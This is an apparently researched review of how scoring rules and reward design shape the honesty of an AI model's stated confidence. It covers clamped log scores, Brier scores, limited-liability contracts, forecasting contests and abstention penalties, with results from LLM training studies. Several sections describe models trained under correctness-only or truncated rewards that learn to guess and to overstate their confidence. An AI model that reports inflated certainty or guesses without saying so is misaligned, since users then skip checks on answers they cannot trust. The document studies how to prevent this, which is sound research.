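| 99.8% (honest) | −0.01443 | −0.01443 |
| 99.9% | −0.01481 | −0.01481 |
| 100% | −0.01382 | −0.01481 |

Under both rules, a wrong answer at 100% confidence scores −6.9. A right answer at 100% confidence scores 0 with the floor and ln 0.999, or about −0.001, with the clamp. This difference determines which report is best. With the floor, reporting 100% instead of 99.9% raises the score for a right answer by 0.001 without lowering the score for a wrong one. For a model that is 99.8% sure, this more than makes up for the expected loss from reporting 99.9% instead of 99.8%.

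In actual training, an expected advantage of 0.0006 may be too small to have much effect, since one confident error lowers the score by 6.9. A probability floor of 0.001 on a yes-or-no question is therefore a minor flaw, and easy to avoid. A score floor of −1 or −3 is a serious flaw, because the distortion covers much of the range of beliefs and the gains from misreporting are large.

When there are more than two outcomes, clamping each probability separately to between 0.001 and 0.999 may make them add up to more than 1. In the example with a hundred alternatives, a report of 100% for the leading answer would become 99.9%, plus 0.1% for each alternative, for a total of 109.9%. This would still score better than the honest report. Rescaling the clamped probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem, because the result is a probability distribution, and no distribution has a better expected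 log score than the true one. An honest report whose probabilities are all inside the limits is unchanged, so it still has the best expected score.

A clamp can be very loose. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores forecasts of whether an AI agent will succeed at a task, and it limits the reported probabilities to between 0.000001 and 0.999999. The worst log score is then −13.8, and the score still distinguishes a 0.1% chance of failure from a 0.001% chance.

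### What a misreport costs

Even without a floor or clamp, proper scores differ greatly in how much they penalize the same mistake. Take a model that is right 99% of the time and reports 99.99%. Its expected log loss rises by

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) ≈ 0.036.

If the true probability is 50% and the model overstates it by the same 0.99 percentage points, the expected log loss rises by only 0.0002. In both cases, the expected Brier score falls by the square of the gap, about 0.0001.

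*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* describes a family of scores that helps explain the difference. Each score assigns a weight w(c) to every probability c between 0 and 1. One can think of c as a decision threshold, such as the confidence above which a user acts on an answer without checking it. Reporting q when the true probability is p leads to the wrong decision only if the threshold lies between p and q. The expected loss from the misreport is the integral of |c − p| × w(c) over the thresholds between p and q.

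For the Brier score the weight is 2 everywhere, so a gap of a given size always costs the same. For the log score it is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 2,000 at 99.95%. Some scores lie in between. With a weight of 1/√(c(1 − c)), for example, the score gives more importance to thresholds near 0 and 1 but still has a limited penalty:

| True probability | Report | Cost under log score | Cost under intermediate score | Cost under Brier score |
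|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.99% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.0031 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 0.0362 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| **Largest penalty for one answer** | | unlimited | 1.57 | 1 |

So a bounded score doesn't have to be as lenient near certainty as the Brier score, because the designer can choose where it is sensitive. The same work tests a bounded score that treats the two kinds of error differently. The penalty is up to 1/30 for forecasting certain failure before a success, but at most 1/60 for forecasting certain success before a failure. Honest forecasting is optimal under all of these scores.

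The table also shows that, near certainty, the log score penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence. When the true probability is 99%, the log score's penalty for overstating it by 0.99 percentage points is about twelve times the penalty for understating it by the same amount. The Brier score's penalties for the two errors are equal. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, the log score gives a better score to the less informative of two comparably wrong forecasts.

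A clamp limits this penalty. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time but reports 100%. Compared with reporting 99%, it loses 0.014 in expected log score if ε = 0.001, and 0.082 if ε = 0.000001. The choice of ε determines how large the penalty for false certainty can be, but it doesn't affect whether honesty is optimal.

### Rare errors and noisy training

These differences matter most when errors are rare but expensive. Suppose an unnoticed error costs $100,000 and a human check costs $50. If the chance of error is 1%, skipping the check costs $1,000 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If the model instead reports 0.01%, the expected cost appears to be only $10, and the user skips the check. The Brier score penalizes this misreport no more than calling a fair coin 51% likely to land heads. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between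 very low and extremely low probabilities matters.

It is harder to say which score works better in training, where a model learns from limited samples. If 1% of answers are wrong, a batch of 64 answers contains no errors 53% of the time. In such a batch, reports of 99.99% do better than reports of 99% under both scores, so training pushes confidence up. The correction comes from the batches that do contain errors. Under the log score, one wrong answer lowers the score of the 99.99% report by an extra 4.6, which cancels its advantage on about 460 right answers. The correction is therefore strong but erratic, which is a good reason to use a clamp.

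The Brier score's rewards are less erratic, but the difference between the two reports is so small that other variation in the reward can hide it. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the Brier score's range. For the average difference between the reports to reach twice its standard error, training would need about 4 million answers with the Brier score and about 700 with the log score. Without any other variation, it would need about 1,600 and 650, so most of the log score's advantage comes from its size relative to the rest of the reward. Multiplying the Brier score by a constant would also help, but it would increase the effect of every other calibration error too.

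This suggests that a model trained with the Brier score could be well calibrated overall and still be badly overconfident about its most certain answers. ECE would barely reflect the problem. If every answer had a true probability of 99% and a reported one of 99.99%, ECE would be about 0.01, even though errors would be a hundred times as common as reported.

### Training with a clipped log score

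Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with PPO, using a bounded log score as the reward. The model first wrote an answer, then, in a separate step, stated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers treated the answer as fixed and rewarded only the confidence, so the model couldn't increase its reward by giving answers that were easier to judge. They rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1 and gave −3 for responses in the wrong format.

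They describe the limits inconsistently. The main text describes a clamp that keeps the confidence between ε and 1 − ε. The formula in the appendices, with ε = 0.001, instead gives ln max(q, ε) for a right answer and ln min(1 − q, 1 − ε) for a wrong one. This works as a clamp for low confidence, but for a wrong answer at full confidence it still takes the logarithm of zero. Such a reward has no minimum and could not be rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so the formula is probably a misprint and they more likely used the clamp in the main text.

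Using a floor instead of a clamp would have made little difference in this experiment, because it had only eleven confidence levels. Reporting 10 rather than 9 gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is above 97.78% with a clamp, or above 97.76% with a floor. The experiment therefore can't show how a floor and a clamp differ in practice, or how well a model can distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

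At this level of detail, training reduced ECE on TriviaQA from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Before training, the model mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or higher, and afterward it used much more of the scale. The researchers also trained a probe, a small separate classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The probe had a similar ECE but was slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.86 for the trained model's stated confidence.

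The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, AUROC rose by less, to 0.64, and ECE did not improve. A proper reward makes honesty optimal on the training questions, but the model still has to learn which signs of doubt are also reliable on other questions.

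The results on TriviaQA also varied between models:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The smallest model had the best AUROC after training but also the highest ECE. Its confidence scores ranked its answers well by how likely they were to be right, but the scores didn't match its actual accuracy. The clamp is unlikely to explain the high ECE, because it affects only the two ends of the scale, and an average error of 15 points must involve much more than the difference between 98% and 100%. Incomplete training is a more plausible cause, but Bani-Harouni and colleagues did not investigate this, compare different values of ε, or try a Brier reward in the same setup.

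### Cross-entropy and Brier classifiers

Damani and colleagues compare an unbounded and a bounded loss more directly. They had trained two models with a correctness-only reward, one on HotpotQA and one on mathematics problems. For each model, they trained two classifiers to estimate the chance that a response was right. Both classifiers started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model and learned from the same kind of data. One used cross-entropy, which is log loss for a yes-or-no outcome, and the other used squared error, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed.

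| Training data | Test data | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, Brier | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

On questions like those in training, the two losses gave nearly the same results. On unfamiliar questions, cross-entropy gave better calibration after training on HotpotQA and worse calibration after training on mathematics. The Brier classifier had no consistent advantage on these questions even when measured by the Brier score. After training on HotpotQA, its average squared error was 0.32, compared with 0.27 for the cross-entropy classifier. After training on mathematics, the Brier classifier had the lower error, at 0.28 compared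 with 0.34.

The two results point in opposite directions, so they are little evidence for either loss, but they count against the idea that a bounded loss always causes overconfidence. The test is also limited in two important ways. The classifiers learned directly from labeled examples, which avoided much of the noise of reinforcement learning. And the model was right on only 63% of the HotpotQA questions and 73% of the mathematics problems, so few answers may have justified 99% confidence. The two losses differ most in that range, and an average over all answers is a poor measure of how they perform there.

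## What the economics of limited liability says about honest forecasts

Economists studied capped penalties long before anyone trained a language model, because people who sell forecasts usually have limited money to lose. A principal hires an agent, and the contract has limited liability if the agent can't lose more than a fixed amount. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) uses the common version, in which the agent never has to pay the principal. Such an agent profits when a bold forecast comes true and pays nothing when it doesn't.

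*Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (2014) gives the example of an expert who believes that an event is 90% likely. Contract A pays her 1,000 if the event happens and charges her 8,000 if it doesn't. Contract B pays 889,000 and charges 8,000,000. Both are worth 100 to her on average, but she may be unable to pay the larger charge. With full liability, she would sign contract B only if she thought the event was about 90% likely or more. If she has only 8,000 and can walk away from the rest of the debt, she would sign even if she thought it was 1% likely, so the principal learns almost nothing about her belief from her signature.

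*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) credits research from the 1980s with showing that limited liability leads to option-like contracts, which pay only when things go well enough. The holder of an option benefits from a wider spread of outcomes, because the good outcomes pay more and the holder loses nothing more on the bad ones. A confident forecast has a wider spread of payments than a cautious one. In *Contracts for acquiring information*, Clark and Reggiani (2021) say that a contract has to counteract the "undesirable incentives for risk-taking induced by limited liability".

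### Truncating and shifting the payment

Suppose a forecaster receives 0.25 minus the squared error of her report. This is the Brier score plus a constant, chosen so that a report of 50% always earns zero. She believes that an event is 60% likely. An honest report earns 0.09 if the event happens and −0.11 if it doesn't, while a report of 100% earns 0.25 or −0.75. Her expected payments under three versions of the rule are:

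| Payment rule | Report 60% | Report 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Losses allowed | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Losses cut to zero | 0.054 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 added to every payment | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Cutting losses to zero raises the expected payment for the honest report by 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.044. It raises the expected payment for the certain report by 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, because that report had a larger loss to remove. Any report above 50% now earns nothing if the event doesn't happen, and its payment if the event happens keeps growing up to 100%. The best report is therefore always 0% or 100%, whatever the forecaster believes, as with the linear score.

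How much cutting off losses distorts forecasts depends on where the cut falls. Suppose a forecaster is paid k minus the squared error, with losses cut to zero. If their belief p is above 50%, their expected payment is k − p(1 − p) for an honest report and pk for claiming certainty, so honesty pays more only if p is below k. (When the cut also affects the honest report, certainty is already better.) By symmetry, honesty is best for beliefs between 1 − k and k, which is 25% to 75% when k = 0.75 and 10% to 90% when k = 0.9. At k = 1 the payment is never negative, so honesty is always best. A floored log score has the same flaw, though its exact limits differ.

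*LLM eBay* (2026) proposes a marketplace for fine-tuned language models that scores sellers' reports and truncates the scores. The paper proves that honesty remains nearly optimal if truncation has little effect on the honest report and those close to it. This is reassuring about small misreports, but in the example above the tempting report is far from the honest one, and truncation helps it a great deal.

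Adding 0.75 to every payment also removes the losses and leaves honesty optimal. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) contains a short proof that adding a constant to any proper score keeps honesty optimal. A designer who wants to avoid negative payments should therefore add a constant to every payment, and scale the payments down if necessary, rather than truncate them.

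The shift is expensive for a principal who pays in money. A forecaster who knows nothing and reports 50% earns zero before the shift and 0.75 after it, only 0.01 less than the forecaster with some information. If forecasters may decline, the payment for declining has to rise too, or everyone will submit a forecast whether or not they know anything.

### Paying for research within bounds

A bounded score can keep forecasters honest and still give them little reason to learn anything. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* for scores between 0 and 1. The forecaster starts with a known prior belief and can do costly research to improve it. Li and colleagues look for the proper score under which research raises her expected payment the most. If the increase is smaller than her cost, she won't do the research.

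When the prior is 50%, the best score pays the forecaster 1 if the outcome falls on the side of 50% that she chose and 0 otherwise. Without research, she wins half the time. Research that moves her belief to either 75% or 25% lets her win three times in four, which raises her expected payment by 0.25. Under the Brier score plus 1, the same research raises her expected payment by only 0.0625, from 0.75 to 0.8125.

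| Research moves a 50% belief to | Gain under the best score | Gain under the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 55% or 45% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 75% or 25% | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Li and colleagues prove that no proper score with this range can provide a gain above 0.5. They also show that when the best score provides a gain of c, the Brier score's gain can be as low as c², as it is in all three rows. The Brier score is therefore weakest when research is only slightly informative.

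The best score gives the same reward for reports of 60%, 75% and 99%, so it is proper but not strictly proper. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants calibrated probabilities. Li and colleagues note that adding a little of a strictly proper score fixes it. With nine parts of the best score to one part of the Brier score, the research in the middle row is worth 0.23, and exactly 75% is the only optimal report. The designer also has to know the prior to place the dividing line correctly. If the prior is unknown, the Brier score is a reasonable choice, because its guaranteed gain is within a factor of 32 of what any other bounded score could guarantee. That bound is loose, but it doesn't get worse as the research becomes less informative.

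Averaging scores over many questions weakens the incentive further. Suppose there are ten questions with 50% priors, and research has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the answer to each. If the principal applies the best single-question scoring rule to all ten and averages the results, research raises the forecaster's expected score by 0.05. Li and colleagues suggest letting the forecaster choose which question counts. She then has a 65% chance of knowing at least one answer, and research raises her expected score by about 0.33.

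Papireddygari and Waggoner drop the upper limit on payments, keep only limited liability, and ask how little a principal can pay for the research. The forecaster chooses from a menu of contracts, and they show that such a menu is equivalent to a proper score, because her choice reveals her belief. In the cheapest menu, each contract pays only if one particular outcome occurs. The payments are inversely proportional to the prior probabilities, so an uninformed forecaster expects the same payment from every contract. If one outcome has a prior of 80% and the other 20%, the contract on the unlikely outcome pays four times as much.

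Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and can do research that costs $100 and moves the belief to 75% or 25%. Each contract in the cheapest menu pays $400 if its outcome occurs. An uninformed forecaster expects $200. An informed one expects $300, or $200 after paying for the research, which is just enough to make the research worthwhile. The principal therefore pays an expected $300 for research that costs $100. Without limited liability, she could charge a $200 entry fee and get the research at cost. If the $100 research moved the belief only to 55% or 45%, the expected payment would rise to $1,100.

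The best contract is even simpler for forecasts of a quantity, such as next week's electricity demand. Wu (2024), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, considers a principal with a fixed budget who wants the most precise forecast possible. For many common error distributions, including the normal distribution, the best contract pays the whole budget if the forecast is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. This doesn't distort the forecast, since the agent does best by reporting the center of their belief. But the principal can't learn from the forecast how sure the agent is. Wu notes that asking agents to report their precision as well wouldn't help, because they would report whatever paid the most.

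### Contests with a single prize

Many forecasters compete for a prize or a place on a leaderboard, so they care about beating others rather than about the score itself. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 80% and another who believes it is 90%. If both are honest, the first gets the better score only when the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she instead reports 95%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she considers 80% likely. Contestants do this in practice. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said he modeled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

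Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly optimal. Their repair is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, each one wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

A forecaster can't influence the other scores, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score, and honesty does that. For the forecaster who believes 80%, facing a rival who reports 90%, the chances of winning are:

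| Selection rule | Report 80% | Report 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Best Brier score wins | 20% | 80% |
| Lottery based on Brier scores | 50.5% | 49.4% |

The lottery works only because the score is bounded. With a log score, a confident error could make the formula give a negative probability. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that gives forecasters an incentive to report honestly can rank them by an unbounded score.

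The drawback is that luck largely determines who wins. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. If there are many independent events, the organizer can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of getting the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

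*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary contests can reward dishonest forecasts even when they cover a large number of events, contrary to what many people have assumed. In its counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probabilities, all of them 90% or 10%, and the others know nothing and report 50%. The informed forecaster improves her chance of winning by reporting 70% and 30%. This lowers her expected score but also makes it less variable, which protects her lead. So the same prize can push weak forecasters toward overconfidence and a strong one toward underconfidence. Monroe and colleagues also prove that when only two forecasters compete, they will be roughly honest if each is sufficiently uncertain about the other's ability.

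### Limited budgets, risk aversion and outside interests

A limit on what agents can lose can make their forecasts more cautious. In some prediction markets, each trader changes the current probability and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) studies traders who may only make changes whose worst possible loss is within their budget. Suppose the market uses the log score and stands at 50%, and a trader believes the probability is 90%. Moving the forecast to 90% risks a loss of ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. With a budget of 0.5, she can move it only to about 70%.

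Under limited liability, losses beyond the limit are forgiven, which makes bold reports less risky. The market's budget rule instead rules out bold reports by preventing traders from risking those losses, so the forecast stays closer to where it started.

In *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015) ask whether traders who share a belief but have small budgets can move a forecast as far as one trader with their combined budget. In the example, a second trader with the same belief and budget would move the forecast to 82%, where a single trader with a budget of 1 would have put it. They prove that this generally holds in log-score markets but can fail with the quadratic score when there are more than two outcomes.

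Fortnow and Sami prove that, under any smooth score with three or more outcomes, a trader with a limited budget won't always move the forecast straight toward her belief. Traders with different beliefs may make the same change, so nobody can work out what they believed. Fortnow and Sami's solution is to have traders deposit their budgets and report their full beliefs, and the market then moves the forecast part of the way toward each reported belief.

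Risk aversion also leads to more cautious reports. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, November 2026) describes an analyst who thinks a project is 75% likely to succeed and receives 100 × (1 − squared error). An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst would rather report 50% and earn 75 for certain. A less risk-averse analyst, who values an even chance of 0 or 100 at about 38, would report 68% in the paper's model.

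If the principal knows how risk-averse the analyst is, she can adjust the payments to make honesty optimal again. Liu and Saona show exactly which adjusted scores work. They also prove that a score that is proper for every degree of risk aversion can reveal at most which outcome the analyst considers more likely. They note that a lottery avoids this limitation. If the score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize, every analyst who wants the prize tries to maximize that chance, whatever their attitude to risk.

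They also extend Li and colleagues' work on research incentives. The best bounded score still separates reports above the prior from those below it, but its payments now also depend on risk aversion. Risk aversion can raise or lower an analyst's incentive to do research. With a score that pays 1 for choosing the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise, research that moves the belief to 75% or 25% is worth 0.25 to a risk-neutral analyst, 0.263 to a moderately risk-averse one, and almost nothing to an extremely risk-averse one.

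These results all assume that the agent cares only about the payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a forecaster who also cares what the principal does with the forecast. For example, a mayor will move a ceremony indoors to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the mayor's threshold is 50% and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 45%, reporting just over 50% lowers his expected payment under the Brier score by only about 0.0025, so even a tiny kickback would outweigh the loss. Boutilier shows that the principal can restore honesty by adjusting the payment so that the payment and the outside benefit together form a proper score, but she has to know how large the benefit is.

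### How far this applies to training

The comparison with training works best for truncated losses. Reinforcement learning aims to maximize the average reward, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains for language models, so the calculations above, which depend only on averages, apply to it too. A reward of 0.25 minus the squared error, with negative values set to zero, would favor reports of 100% over honest reports of 60%, as it does for a human forecaster. The usual correctness-only reward is also a limited-liability payoff, since a wrong answer carries no penalty.

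The economic reasons for limited liability don't apply to training. A model in training owns no wealth, so it can't go bankrupt or default, and a penalty of 8,000,000 is as easy to impose as one of 8. Designers instead limit penalties to keep training stable. They can also add the extra 0.75 to rewards without spending money, whereas a principal with a real budget has to weigh honesty against cost.

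The standard objective also includes no risk aversion, so a report with a higher average reward is better even if the reward varies more, although the variation makes learning noisier. The results on effort apply only loosely, because further reasoning doesn't lower a model's reward unless the reward includes a penalty for it, such as one for long responses. The gains in the Brier column are small, which matters in training mainly because noise can hide them.

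A model can learn to exaggerate like a contestant without having a contestant's motives. Suppose it gives the same answer in five responses, with stated confidences of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If training kept only the response with the best Brier score, it would keep the 90% report when the answer was right and the 50% report when it was wrong, but never the honest 60% report. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, resembles Witkowski and colleagues' lottery and doesn't create this problem.

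The economic results identify the best report for an agent who can find it, but training can reinforce only the reports a model tries. For example, if a model never states more than 90%, the truncated reward would push it toward 90%.

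## Rewards that charge nothing for a wrong answer

A correctness-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as an honest "I don't know".

### Why guessing always pays

If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns about 0.003 points on average. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that, for any beliefs, at least one answer earns more on average than abstaining, provided that one of a finite list of answers must be right. The chances of the listed answers then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero.

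The incentive to abstain depends on how much lower a wrong answer scores than an abstention, so lowering the minimum reward doesn't help by itself. Some designers give −1 for a wrong answer, but if abstaining also scores −1, a guess earns 2p − 1 on average, which still beats abstaining for any p above zero.

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that deducts nothing for wrong answers. If two models know the same things and only one of them guesses when unsure, the guesser gets the higher expected score. Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

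| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the plain question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. A penalty of 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini also scores higher when the prompt explains that only right answers earn credit. Only about one in ten of the additional answers it gave with that prompt were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have gotten wrong.

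### What happens to stated confidence

Correctness-only rewards ignore stated confidence, so they don't directly encourage overconfidence. If a model states its confidence after its answer, training with these rewards doesn't raise or lower that confidence on average. It also doesn't correct a model that was already overconfident, or one whose stated confidence shifts as a side effect of other changes.

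Results from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, fit this account. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a correctness-only reward and tested it on three sets of competition problems. For a model that is overconfident throughout, accuracy plus calibration error is roughly its average stated confidence:

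| Test | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | Implied average confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59% → 71% | 0.33 → 0.22 | 92% → 93% |
| AIME 2025 | 47% → 61% | 0.45 → 0.30 | 92% → 91% |
| BeyondAIME | 29% → 36% | 0.63 → 0.56 | 92% → 92% |

The model became more accurate, and its confidence hardly changed. Damani and colleagues found a less favorable result after training on HotpotQA. On six datasets not used in training, accuracy stayed at about 54%, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which implies that average confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100%. However, they prompted the base and trained models for confidence differently, which may explain some of the increase.

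Training can still favor confident text indirectly, through what the model writes before its answer. A model that dwells on its doubts and ends with "I don't know" always gets a reward of 0, while one that dismisses them and guesses sometimes gets 1. Training therefore reinforces dismissing doubts, and a confidence report that follows such reasoning will probably be high. Training also discourages vague answers. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which may be all the model knows but is unlikely to get credit on a question about a date.

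### How a penalty sets a threshold

Now let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering earns

p − (1 − p) × L

on average, which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). The penalty therefore determines how confident a model should be before it answers:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

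A cap on the penalty for wrong answers limits how much caution a model can learn from the reward. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and no score can be below −1, a model that is 51% sure gets a higher expected reward by answering, however harmful a mistake would be.

This limit applies only if the other two rewards stay fixed. In general, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds

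(reward for abstaining − reward for wrong) / (reward for right − reward for wrong).

Suppose a designer wants a 90% threshold but has to keep rewards between −1 and 1. Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −9 for a wrong answer give that threshold, but the −9 is out of range. Raising it to −1 lowers the threshold to 50%. Dividing all three rewards by 9 keeps the threshold at 90%, with 1/9 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.9 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer also give a 90% threshold. Any threshold below 100% can fit into any range, but at high thresholds a right answer gets only slightly more reward than abstaining. At 99%, the difference is a hundredth of the range, which other variation in the reward can easily hide.

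### Evaluations that state the penalty

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* applies the guessing argument to benchmarks as well as training. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models, so a scoring rule can shape a model even if they never use it as a training reward. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and its grading instructions may still place "I don't know" below a response with factual errors. A few separate tests for hallucination (confident false statements) can't offset this if the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

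The paper proposes "open-rubric" evaluations, in which the prompt includes the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but a model can't adjust to a penalty that is hidden from it. With an open rubric, the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

To illustrate, the researchers ran four frontier models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without a simple check for hallucinations. The check has the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. When the rubric says that errors cost nothing, the model instead picks the better of its two answers. Each cell shows the average score without the check, then with it:

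| Model | No rubric, no penalty | No rubric, penalty 1 | Rubric, no penalty | Rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

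Under ordinary accuracy, in the first column, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer who cares about accuracy has a reason not to use it. With an open rubric, the check helps every model, with or without a penalty, though the improvement in the third column comes from choosing between two answers rather than from abstaining. In the second column, even a hidden penalty makes the check worthwhile. The main benefit of stating the penalty is that models can respond to it. Without the check, all four scored higher when the 1-point penalty for errors was stated.

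They didn't respond enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give a stronger reason to doubt that stating the penalty is enough. They told 11 frontier models the penalty for a wrong answer and asked them to maximize their expected score on grade-school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made little difference. They conclude that caution has to come from training. On SimpleQA, by contrast, models nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The type of question may explain the difference, since gaps in a model's knowledge of obscure facts may be easier for it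 to detect than mistakes in its reasoning.

These findings don't refute the case for open rubrics, because a test that models currently fail can still give developers a reason to improve them. But the SimpleQA experiment shows only that the scoring rule would favor a particular check, not that developers would train different models if benchmarks changed. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a rubric are closer to ordinary use. It also notes that dividing responses into right, wrong and abstaining excludes partial expressions of doubt such as "I would guess".

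### Training with three-valued rewards

Several groups have used the penalty rule as a training reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained models with GRPO on factual questions from a benchmark called CRAG and compared this reward with a two-valued one that gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. They also tried giving −0.5 or 0.5 for abstaining, which moves the threshold to 25% or 75%. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with retrieved documents in the prompt, follow the thresholds closely:

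| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% reduced the model's right answers by 6.1 points and its wrong answers by 3.6 points. About 63% of the answers it stopped giving would therefore have been right, as expected if its confidence in them was between 50% and 75%. The change from 25% to 50% fits this expectation less well, since only about 13% of the answers it stopped giving then would have been right.

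GRPO can train a model to abstain when it is more likely to be wrong than right, without measuring the model's confidence. If right answers earn 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers -1, an abstention scores above its group's average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. The two-valued reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so a group containing only those provides no training signal, and a group that also contains a right answer discourages abstaining.

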